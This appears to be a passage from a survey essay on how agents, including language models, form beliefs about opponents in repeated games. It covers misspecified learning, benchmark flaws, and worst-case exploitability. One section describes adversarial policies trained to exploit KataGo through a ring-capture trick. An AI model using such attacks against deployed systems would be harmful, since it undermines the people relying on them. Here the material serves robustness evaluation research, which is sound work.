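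$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q_\sigma(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q_\sigma(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is how often the player takes action $x$, $Q_\sigma(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$ after that action, and $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability according to the hypothesis. The best fit has the smallest $K$. Over $t$ rounds, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by roughly $e$ to the power of $t$ times the difference in their misfits, so the worse one loses all its weight. The first driver meets both conditions, apart from her forced experiments.

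The data depend on the player's own actions, so the best-fitting belief does too. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, for revenues of 68 and 20. It knows that demand falls as the price rises, but it underestimates how steeply demand can fall. After charging 2 for a while, it expects to sell 10 units at the higher price and earn 100, which is more than it earns now. After charging 10, it expects more than 50 from the lower price, which again looks like an improvement. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36, each time earning 48 less on average than it would by charging 2. It never learns the true demand, even though it keeps trying both prices.

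Another example is an instructor who praises or criticizes students. The feedback has no effect, but students who have just done unusually badly tend to do better next time, and those who have done unusually well tend to do worse. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. Criticizing good work hurts her reputation in proportion to how good the work is. If her reputation falls by about 1.8 points for each point by which the work is above average, she ends up criticizing everyone outside the top 16 per cent.

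Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that players treat their environment as unchanging and don't try to influence each other's future moves. Berk-Nash equilibrium also connects the different kinds of false belief. When the truth is among a player's hypotheses, it is a self-confirming equilibrium if the data can't single out the truth, and a Nash equilibrium if the data always can, including about actions the player doesn't take.

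### False beliefs that pay

One might expect competition to remove agents with wrong models, since they make worse decisions. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) examines this in a population where people with different models play each other, and models whose users earn more become more common.

A wrong model never beats the correct one when a person's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else, but in games it can. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the price exceeds their unit cost by 12 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one thinks that extra output lowers the price only half as much as it really does. It produces 6, its rival's best response is to cut back to 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18 to the rival's 9. The mistaken firm also predicts the price correctly, because it underestimates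 demand by just enough to cancel its other mistake, so it has no reason to change its mind.

A false belief helps a firm here because it works like a commitment to produce more. The advantage depends on the rival knowing what kind of firm it faces and adjusting its output. If nobody could recognize the mistaken firms, all firms would face the same mix of opponents, and those with the correct model would do at least as well.

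The researchers also show that the success of a wrong model can depend on how many others use it. In an investment game, people who overestimate the benefit of investing together do better than accurate players once they are common, but worse when they are rare, regardless of whom they play against. This happens because they learn from the games they play, so their beliefs change with the mix of opponents. An evaluator could therefore rank such an agent below accurate ones after testing it alone among them, but above them after testing a population made up mostly of such agents.

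Accurate and mistaken players can also coexist. In a centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Each decision to continue adds to the total, but a player who continues loses out if the other then stops. When both players are accurate, the first stops immediately and both get nothing. Mistaken players assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn. They see that opponents rarely stop, so they continue almost to the end and both sides gain. In a ten-turn game where each decision to continue adds 1 to the total and a player who continues loses 2 if the other then stops, the researchers' formula gives a stable population in which 75 per cent make this mistake.

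That figure assumes the population is in the equilibrium where play continues longest. In some other equilibria, the mistaken players stop immediately and never learn how opponents behave later. If the player who stops takes everything, the accurate players earn more than the mistaken ones however common each type is, even in the equilibrium with the longest play.

### When learning succeeds

Players do learn enough under some conditions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game who update by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to their beliefs will eventually forecast play accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". As Kang states this condition, a player may give an event zero probability only if its true probability is zero.

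The experimenting driver breaks this rule. Her assumption gives zero probability to his swerves coinciding with her experiments forever, but they do. A player satisfies the rule if she gives the opponent's true strategy any positive probability at the start. But a player can sometimes learn without meeting this condition. A driver with a smooth prior over how often an opponent swerves gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 90 per cent, but she can still learn it by counting.

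John Nachbar showed in 1997 that players sometimes cannot both hold such beliefs and respond optimally after every possible history. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that they need to respond optimally only along the path that play actually takes, though even this is impossible in some games.

Kang extends these results to language-model agents. They don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, so he models them as picking one hypothesis about the opponent at random, according to its current probability, and responding optimally to it. If an agent gives one strategy a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, this costs it at most 0.18 in expected payoff by its own beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss vanishes as the agent becomes certain. His main guarantee for these agents requires that:

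- The game repeats forever, everyone sees every action and the payoffs are known.
- At least one player could announce a move, let the others respond in their own interest, and still get at least as much as the others could hold that player to as punishment. Chicken passes this test, but rock-paper-scissors fails it.
- Each agent has a finite list of strategies the others might be using, and gives the true one a positive probability.
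- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would give the agent different payoffs from the true one.
- Each agent plans for the whole future against the strategy it picked, and the play that follows is that plan.

From some point on, play then stays as close as you like to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the agents approach. Rival hypotheses about situations that never arise can also persist, so agents may still have false beliefs like the first driver's. A second version of the theorem covers agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy results.

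It is hard to ensure that the true strategy is on the list. If the opponent is also learning, its strategy includes its starting beliefs, how it updates them and how it chooses, and the list has to cover all three.

In the Qwen 3.5-27B simulations from the previous section, Kang compared three ways of choosing a move and ran each of the five games 20 times. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

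| How the agent chooses | Any equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt | Named equilibrium, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, reasoning switched off | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicts the next move, then responds | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infers the opponent's strategy, then plans ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is a lenient measure because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as success in the prisoner's dilemma. The other two show a large benefit from planning ahead. But the prompt described the cooperative strategies and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow them, so Kang presents the result as a test of whether agents can carry out such a strategy once they have favourable beliefs. The result doesn't show that agents from different developers would form those beliefs by themselves.

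### What stable play leaves open

The proposer in Clifton's example could pass any number of tests in games where reputation matters, because offers just above 0.2 are optimal there under either explanation and the responder accepts them all. But it gets nothing in its first one-off game. Stable and apparently optimal behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence about an agent's beliefs in situations the test didn't include.

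A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) traces both this problem and self-confirming equilibrium to "superstitions", which are false beliefs about situations that don't arise. Those situations can arise under a new policy or when an agent is deployed somewhere new.

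Evaluators can look for such beliefs, but the right test depends on why the belief has survived. They can expose the first driver's original mistake by running a program that goes straight against the second driver. The program earns +1, so her regret is 2, which she could not have discovered by swerving. More games of the same kind would not distinguish between the two explanations of the responder's refusals, so evaluators have to change the conditions and run some one-off games. When the first driver's software already experiments but she misreads the results, the evidence is in the existing records. Her forecasts give the second driver the same chance of swerving in every game, yet he swerves only when she goes straight.

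## Does a good score show that a language model understands its opponent?

A model can score well without understanding its opponent, either by following a rule that ignores the opponent or because its opponents broke the rules of the game. Several studies from 2026 therefore tested what models believed about their opponents separately from how well they played, or compared recorded results with what the models had written.

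### Winning without looking

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against simple programs. In each of 50 rounds, both players chose one of two places at the same time. The seeker got 1 if they chose the same place and −1 if they didn't, and the hider got the opposite. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew the exact probability that each would choose either place next.

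The win-stay/lose-shift program repeats its choice after winning and changes it after losing. You can beat it by switching places every round. Suppose you are the seeker and have just looked on the left. If the program was hiding there, it lost and will move to the right. If it was on the right, it won and will stay, so either way it will be on the right next. The same method works for a hider. A player who alternates and ignores the opponent's moves therefore wins every round after the first and scores 48 or 50.

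In one condition, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 in all 20 matches. The score doesn't show whether it worked out the opposing program's rule or simply alternated. Against ToM2, a program that models how its opponent learns, the same model averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider. Choosing at random would have averaged 0, so ToM2 was evidently predicting its moves.

### Having a forecast and using it

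To win by understanding its opponent, a model has to forecast the opponent's next move and then choose the best reply to that forecast. Xie and colleagues found that models can fail at either step.

In one test, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down its prediction of the opponent's move and its best reply before moving. The reply fitted the prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions when the model was the hider, but in only 394 when it was the seeker. As seeker, it would therefore usually have made the wrong move even if it had predicted the opponent perfectly.

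The researchers also rewarded a version of this model for accurate forecasts and for replies that fitted them. Its replies then fitted its forecasts about 99 per cent of the time, but the forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting 50 per cent, with a mean squared error of 0.117 compared with 0.078. This version averaged −4.4 per match.

Payoffs can also improve while forecasts stay poor. Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its average payoff as seeker against ToM2 from −13.5 to +2.3. A related version also improved in both roles, but its forecasts on six recorded matches were much worse than a constant 50 per cent. This is possible because a seeker makes the same move whether it puts the chance of "left" at 51 or 99 per cent.

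The most informative test replaced a model's belief with the correct one. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, GPT-5.4 had to forecast the opponent's move and choose its own. Each time, the researchers gave it a probability for what the opponent expected it to do, which was either the model's own estimate, the true value from the program, or a value from a different match.

GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7 per cent) when it used its own estimates, and in 52 (96.3 per cent) when it was given the true values, which also reduced its forecasting error from 0.043 to 0.015. When it was given values from other matches, it did worse than with the true ones by an average of 0.30 per decision, so the content of the belief affected its choices.

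GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief but had trouble forming one. In a separate test on 24 matches, its estimates of what the opponent expected had about twice the squared error of always guessing 50 per cent. Its forecasts of the opponent's move had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.019 for a predictor given the same histories. The histories contained useful information that GPT-5.4 missed, although the predictor had the advantage of being trained specifically for this task.

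Even a score of 52 out of 54 requires little insight once the model has the right belief. A seeker who expects you on the left will look there, so you should hide on the right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could produce the result. They also note that they tested only one game, with two actions, in which many different beliefs lead to the same move. The substitution test used recorded matches, so the model's choices couldn't affect what the opponent did next.

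### Playing well against the wrong opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can misidentify its opponent and still play well. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied 250 games of 30 rounds played by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The model saw the last ten rounds and was told in its prompt that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round.

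The model played 50 games against each of five programs. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move. Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever. The table shows how often the model correctly identified the program after reasoning, and the average probability it gave to the best action.

| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of best action |
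|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 87% |
| Grim | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |

When it faced the random program, the model identified its opponent only slightly better than by guessing among the five types, yet it nearly always favoured the best action. The random program cooperates half the time whatever the model does, so defecting earns an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Defecting is also the best reply to the programs that always cooperate or always defect. A program that defects in every round would therefore play perfectly against three of the five opponents without knowing anything about them.

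A model that fails to identify Grim doesn't necessarily reason badly, because once Grim's switch to defection is no longer in the ten-round record, Grim looks the same as the program that always defects. Defecting is then the best reply, but the model would have earned more by never provoking Grim, and judging each round separately doesn't reveal that earlier mistake.

A model loses many points if it mistakes tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. The model made this mistake more often as mutual defections accumulated, and it defected more. Suppose the opponent is tit-for-tat and both players have just defected. If the model defects forever, its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3. If it goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 in the next round and 3 in each later one, for an expected total of 7. The model could find out which program it faces by cooperating once and giving up 1 point,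 since tit-for-tat would cooperate in the following round.

More reasoning made the model do worse. The probability it gave to the best action against tit-for-tat fell from 71 per cent before reasoning to 35 per cent afterwards. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it ended by misidentifying its opponent, it had favoured the right one earlier in its reasoning.

### The case that models do form beliefs

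Tirapongprasert and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that models' beliefs guide their play. They interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning, asked which type of opponent it was facing and which action it would choose, and recorded the probabilities of its answers. For all five opponents, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its chosen action better than changes in the action predicted later changes in the belief. Against the program that always cooperates, the belief typically settled 40 per cent of the way through the reasoning, while the choice of action settled only near the end.

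This suggests that the model identifies its opponent first and then decides what to do. However, the questions listed the five possible types, which may have led the model to use categories it otherwise wouldn't have. The order also doesn't prove that the belief caused the action, because any text that discusses the opponent before announcing a move would show a similar order. The researchers conclude only that beliefs help guide decisions. Their result fits the GPT-5.4 experiment, in which changing the belief did change the action. Both studies suggest that models can act on a belief about an opponent, but that the belief is often wrong.

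Older evidence for understanding comes from false-belief tasks, which are stories that test whether a model can tell what a character will think or do when she doesn't know something the reader knows. According to *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of these tasks, a rate he compared with that of six-year-olds. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. Even if a model succeeded despite such changes, that wouldn't show whether it can follow a real opponent who is adapting to it.

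### Moves that no model made

Unlike the scores discussed so far, those in the first release of the benchmark that *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures* corrects were often based on moves the models hadn't made. That release covered 1,855 games among seven models and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (fragments of text). Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing, and the software then filled in a move.

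In the prisoner's dilemma, the default when a model returned nothing was defection. These filled-in defections made up 78 per cent of the moves of a model called Kimi K2, which the first release had praised for its "strategic defection timing". In a sealed-bid auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing looked like an ideal player.

The defaults also distorted other models' ratings. In a bluffing game, wins over opponents that hadn't answered raised the surviving models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 626 to 136 points once the researchers removed the invalid results.

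The equilibrium target for the same bluffing game was wrong in the first release. Each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The target was for players to bluff 34 per cent of the time when they held 1, 2 or 3, but this figure came from different payoffs. In the equilibrium the researchers have now computed, players always bluff with 1 or 2 and otherwise tell the truth, so they bluff on two thirds of the low numbers. The researchers don't claim that this is the only equilibrium, so the corrected target may be one of several.

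In the last two rounds, the models bluffed in 51.5 per cent of their genuine answers. The recorded rate was only 34.4 per cent because it included default moves, which were never bluffs. The models had seemed to approach the old target because this lower rate happened to be close to it, but the target itself was wrong.

Matching the right target wouldn't prove much either. In a small test where GPT-4o-mini played copies of itself, it bluffed on 8 per cent of low numbers with the original instructions and 67 per cent with a more formal version. The second figure is almost exactly the equilibrium rate, but the formal wording seems unlikely to have taught the model the equilibrium. Claude Haiku's rate stayed between 58 and 59 per cent whatever the wording.

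In the main data, none of the models the researchers could test followed the equilibrium pattern of bluffing on particular numbers. The assumption that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium-based alternative they tried.

The benchmark had a related flaw in the prisoner's dilemma. It scored cooperation against the equilibrium for players who know which round is the last, which is to defect in every round. But the models had not been told how long the game would last, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know that.

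### Winning because others fail

An invalid move can also decide a game. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams, which played four games. The consequences of an invalid move depended on the game:

| Game | Final-stage games with an error | What happened after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The software entered "cooperate" |
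| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ended |
| Codenames (giving one-word clues to a partner) | 38.6% | An illegal clue ended the game |
| Secret Mafia (finding hidden enemies by discussion) | 50.3% | Some errors were corrected, others ended the game or removed the player |

The effect on rankings could be large. In2AI, which ranked first among small models across the three games other than Secret Mafia, played 69 games of Codenames. It gave an illegal clue in four, an opponent gave one in 34, and the remaining 31 had no errors. If the 34 counted as wins, In2AI could have won just half of the games without errors and still finished with a win rate of about 72 per cent.

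The problem was worse in Secret Mafia. The top-ranked small model made errors in four of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129, and opponents' errors ended 61. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, which left little time to work out who was lying. The researchers conclude that the ranking mainly measured the ability to survive other agents' mistakes. They suggest interpreting any ranking this way if more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

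They consider the prisoner's dilemma one of the two clearest tests, partly because no game ended in a forfeit. That seems generous, because an agent that returned nonsense in every round would appear to have cooperated throughout. In the benchmark described above, an agent that returned nothing looked like a defector. The competition's published logs contain the original text, so other researchers can count how many of the cooperative moves the agents actually chose.

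A player can achieve a high win rate without using a language model during play. One entrant used language models to help train a small network of 6.8 million parameters, which won 78.4 per cent of its Colonel Blotto games.

### Opponents who break the solver's assumptions

Some agents leave the strategy to a game-theoretic solver and use a language model only to write messages. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, entered one in GLEE, a competition in bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. Several of its assumptions failed against live opponents:

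| Situation | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products of uncertain quality | Buyers judge each round separately | Buyers who caught one bluff bought less for the rest of the game |
| Buying from a distrusted seller | The seller deserves another chance | 4.2% of these purchases were good, compared with 76.3% from trusted sellers |
| Bargaining over a sum | One offer is good evidence of the opponent's patience | Erratic opponents caused large errors |
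| Games with no stated limit | There is no last round | Games ended around round 99 or 100 |

The bargaining error shows how a solver can turn a bad belief into a bad offer. In the standard theory of alternating offers, the player making the offer should demand the share

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_{\text{opp}}}{1-\delta_{\text{me}}\,\delta_{\text{opp}}}$$

where each $\delta$ is what a payoff is worth to that player if it comes one round later, as a fraction of its value now. In one game, a single offer raised the agent's estimate of $\delta_{\text{opp}}$ from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own $\delta$ were 0.9, its demand would fall from 69 to 47 per cent of the money. Arnold fixed this by making the estimate respond less to any one offer.

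He also measured how much the agent gained from modelling its opponents. He ran 13,200 simulated games against 11 types of artificial opponent, then repeated them with fixed assumptions in place of the opponent models. Without the models, the average score hardly changed in bargaining (from 0.238 to 0.234) or negotiation (from −0.251 to −0.262), and it rose in persuasion from 0.269 to 0.312.

An evaluator who saw only these scores couldn't tell which version was tracking its opponents. Tracking could still be useful. Arnold kept the persuasion model as protection against dishonest sellers, but didn't measure its value in live games. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

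### What would count as understanding

The simplest check is to run programs that follow simple rules through the same test. If a program that always defects scores as well as the language model, the model's score is no evidence that it understands its opponents. In Chicken, always swerving is the best reply to any driver who swerves less than 11/12 of the time and doesn't react to the other driver's moves. If a test used only such opponents, a program that always swerves would get the top score even though it ignores its opponents' moves.

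A better test uses opponents that a simple rule would treat the same but that are about to act differently. Suppose one driver swerves every second round whatever happens, and another copies the model's last move. The evaluator picks one game against each driver in which the driver has swerved half the time, both players swerved in the latest round, and one round remains.

| Next opponent | What he will do | Best reply | Payoff |
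|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves every second round | Go straight | Swerve | −1 |
| Copies the model's last move | Swerve | Go straight | +1 |

A rule based only on how often the opponent swerves, or only on the last result, makes the same choice in both games and gets at least one wrong. A model that does well in many such pairs must be using more of the history. If the model also outputs a forecast before each choice, evaluators can check whether its forecasts are more accurate than predictions based on past frequencies, and whether substituting a false belief changes its choice as it should.

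Xie and colleagues set a similar standard for crediting a model with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. The model must make accurate forecasts in live play, and those forecasts must depend on the content of the belief. The tasks must also be ones where simpler strategies lead to different actions. None of the models they tested met this standard, though newer models may do better. A developer who only needs an agent to predict its opponents could accept a lower standard, as long as the forecasts remain accurate with opponents the agent did not meet in training.

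## Does testing against the worst opponent remove the need for beliefs?

A worst-case test scores an agent against whichever opponent would hurt it most, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict how other players will behave. This works best in two-player zero-sum games, but even there the evaluator has to judge whether the test found the worst opponent and how likely the agent is to meet that opponent. In other games, the evaluator also has to decide what the worst opponent wants.

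### How exploitable is a biased player?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy $x$ is the furthest its expected payoff can fall below the value of the game, $V$:

$$\text{ex}(x) = V - \min_y u(x,y)$$

where $y$ is the opponent's strategy. Take a rock-paper-scissors program that throws rock 20 per cent of the time, paper 20 per cent and scissors 60 per cent. An opponent who always throws rock wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 20 per cent, for an average of 0.4. Always throwing scissors breaks even against this program, and always throwing paper loses 0.4. The value of the game is 0, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 per round. A program that always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and one that throws each a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

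Here we only had to check three replies. An exact calculation for a large game has to go through every position, and no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{160}$ points at which a player makes a decision. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an opponent instead. They freeze the agent, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for a second program. That program plays the frozen agent over and over, looks ahead using the agent's own strategy to predict its replies, and learns from the results. If the best opponent it finds is $\hat y$, then

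$$V - u(x,\hat y) \;\le\; \text{ex}(x)$$

The result is a lower bound, because training may have missed a better opponent. In Leduc poker, a game small enough to solve exactly, the method found 86 per cent of the exploitability of a player that acts at random. In a much larger poker game, it found 69 per cent for a player that always calls, while an older method designed for poker found 99 per cent. For a player that acts at random, it found 99 per cent and the older method found 65. An evaluator should therefore try several methods and keep the highest figure.

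Sometimes training an attacker reveals no weakness. Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at different stages of its training. They could exploit an early version but not the later ones, probably because the attacker had no wins to learn from. But even the full program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so it was almost certainly beatable.

### The blind spot of a superhuman Go program

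Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar method against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training their first attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go program, and they note that human players would have scored those games as wins for the program. Whether this is a real weakness therefore depends on which rules matter to the evaluator.

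Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which used 4,096 steps of search per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. If the two sides play each colour equally often, the value of Go is a 50 per cent win rate, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

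Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Ranked by average results against ordinary opponents, KataGo would be near the top and the attacker near the bottom. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to defend itself. Its developers had been starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings since December 2022. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

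| KataGo version | Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Practice with ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

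The most recent network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. Each defence worked well against the attacks it was built for. The final defender from the nine-round contest beat all the earlier attackers, so an evaluator who tested it only against them would have judged it nearly unexploitable. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, and it won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move.

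They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and the ring attack still worked. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does. If so, KataGo's mistake resembles that of the driver who never goes straight and so never learns that the other driver would swerve.

Wang and colleagues found that the defences did make attackers train more for each extra percentage point of wins. They think much more defensive training might eventually mean that attacks need too much computation to be practical.

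The amount of computation an attacker needs is useful to know, because exploitability alone can't distinguish a strong agent with one rare weakness from a hopeless one. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play and a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but an attacker needs more computation to beat the first.

### What does the worst opponent want?

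In a zero-sum game, the opponent who does best for himself is also the one who does the most harm. In Chicken these are different opponents, and they rank the first driver's strategies in opposite orders:

| First driver | Payoff against an opponent who wants to harm her | Payoff against an opponent who wants the most for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Always goes straight | −12 | +1 |

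Both tests still depend on beliefs about the other driver. In both columns, the opponent knows her strategy before he chooses. Swerving scores better in the first column, but only against an opponent who would accept −12 himself to make her lose 12, which few drivers would do. Going straight scores better in the second, but that assumes he knows she will go straight. If he doesn't, they may crash.

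Evaluators can instead measure how much the players could gain by deviating from what they do together. With the regret formula from the first section, the total is

$$\text{NashConv}(x) = \sum_i \max_{a_i} \text{regret}_i(a_i, x)$$

Exploitability, measured by how much each player could gain by changing only their own strategy, is zero at every Nash equilibrium. That includes the one in the stag hunt where both players hunt hare, though both would do better hunting stag. It is also zero at both pure equilibria of Chicken, but the drivers crash if each follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

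With three players, this can happen even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose heads, anyone who switches alone loses 2, so this is an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero. All choosing tails is another. But a player trained to choose heads loses 2 every round against two players trained to choose tails. A worst-case test in which one opponent controls both other players would detect this risk, but it would also assume that they are working together against her.

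### Hard to beat, or good at winning?

A player who is hard to beat may still win little from a weak one. When Timbers and colleagues had their nearly unexploitable Leduc poker program play a badly flawed one, it won only about 30 per cent of what the best reply to that opponent would have won.

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures both how much an agent wins and how hard it is to beat. The agent plays 1,000-round matches against 43 programs, including the biased player from the start of this section. Most of the programs were entries in competitions in the early 2000s. The first score is the agent's average result against a randomly chosen program. The second is how much it loses to whichever of the 43 does best against it.

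| Agent | Average result | Loss to worst opponent among the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201 | 46 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Equal chance of each move | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg, Phasenbott and Biopic are competition entries. PopRL, the researchers' own learning agent, trains partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself.

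The researchers combine the two scores by subtracting the second from the first, which puts Biopic ahead of Phasenbott. They say other weights may suit other purposes. Suppose an agent will meet its worst opponent with probability $w$ and a random program otherwise. On the unrounded figures, Phasenbott is the better choice if $w$ is below about 32 per cent, and Biopic is better if $w$ is above that. The choice between them therefore depends on a belief about which opponents the agent will meet, even though the worst-case scores do not.

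The second score is also only an estimate of exploitability, and it can be too low or too high. The researchers trained new opponents against each of the 43 programs, and these opponents won an average of 420 per match, compared with 316 for the best opponent already among the 43. Playing each move with equal chance has an exploitability of exactly 0 but scores 9, mainly because the score is the largest of many noisy averages, and the largest tends to be one raised by luck.

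The estimate is far too low for an agent built on Chinchilla 70B, an early language model. The researchers gave the model the history of the match, asked it for the opponent's most likely next move, and always played the move that beats that prediction. The agent did well on average for a model with no training on the task. But none of its choices are random, so an opponent with a copy of the model could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds. Its true exploitability is therefore 1,000, compared with the 46 that the benchmark's programs found.

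A worst-case score depends on what the evaluator assumes the opponent knows. In the Go attacks, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An attacker with less access might find fewer weaknesses, although the ring attack won a few games against two other Go programs it had never trained against.

Results for newer language models can also provide lower bounds on exploitability. In the hide-and-seek matches run by Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's losses to ToM2 mean that its exploitability as hider was at least about 16 points per 50-round match. ToM2 wasn't trained specifically to beat this model, so an opponent that was might well win more.

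### Trusting a model of the opponent, up to a point

If you think you know how an opponent plays, you can give up some protection in return for larger winnings. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose a way to do this called a restricted Nash response. You assume that the opponent follows your model of him, $m$, with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts you most. You then choose the strategy $x$ that maximizes

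$$p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\min_z u(x,z)$$

where $z$ is the opponent's strategy when he is free. At $p=0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it gives the best response to the model.

Suppose your model is the biased rock-paper-scissors player who throws scissors 60 per cent of the time. The best strategy changes at two values of $p$:

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Your strategy | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff against the worst opponent |
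|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/9 and 5/6 | Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Above 5/6 | Always rock | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the maximum risk. It never throws paper, which loses to scissors, but it throws enough scissors to limit its losses if the opponent switches to paper.

At $p = 3/4$, the middle strategy earns an average of 0.12 even if the opponent plays as harmfully as he can whenever he isn't following the model. But if he follows the model only half the time, the strategy loses 0.03, and playing each move equally often would have been better. The method limits the harm from a false model, but $p$ is itself a belief and can be wrong.

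You can also start by deciding the most you are willing to lose. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, so it earns at least $V-\varepsilon$ on average against any opponent. Safe exploitation means choosing the ε-safe strategy that does best against your model of the opponent. If you will risk at most 0.1 per round against the biased player, you can use the middle strategy 30 per cent of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. You then gain 0.08 per round if the model is right. If it is wrong, your expected loss over 1,000 rounds is at most 100, though bad luck could make the actual loss larger.

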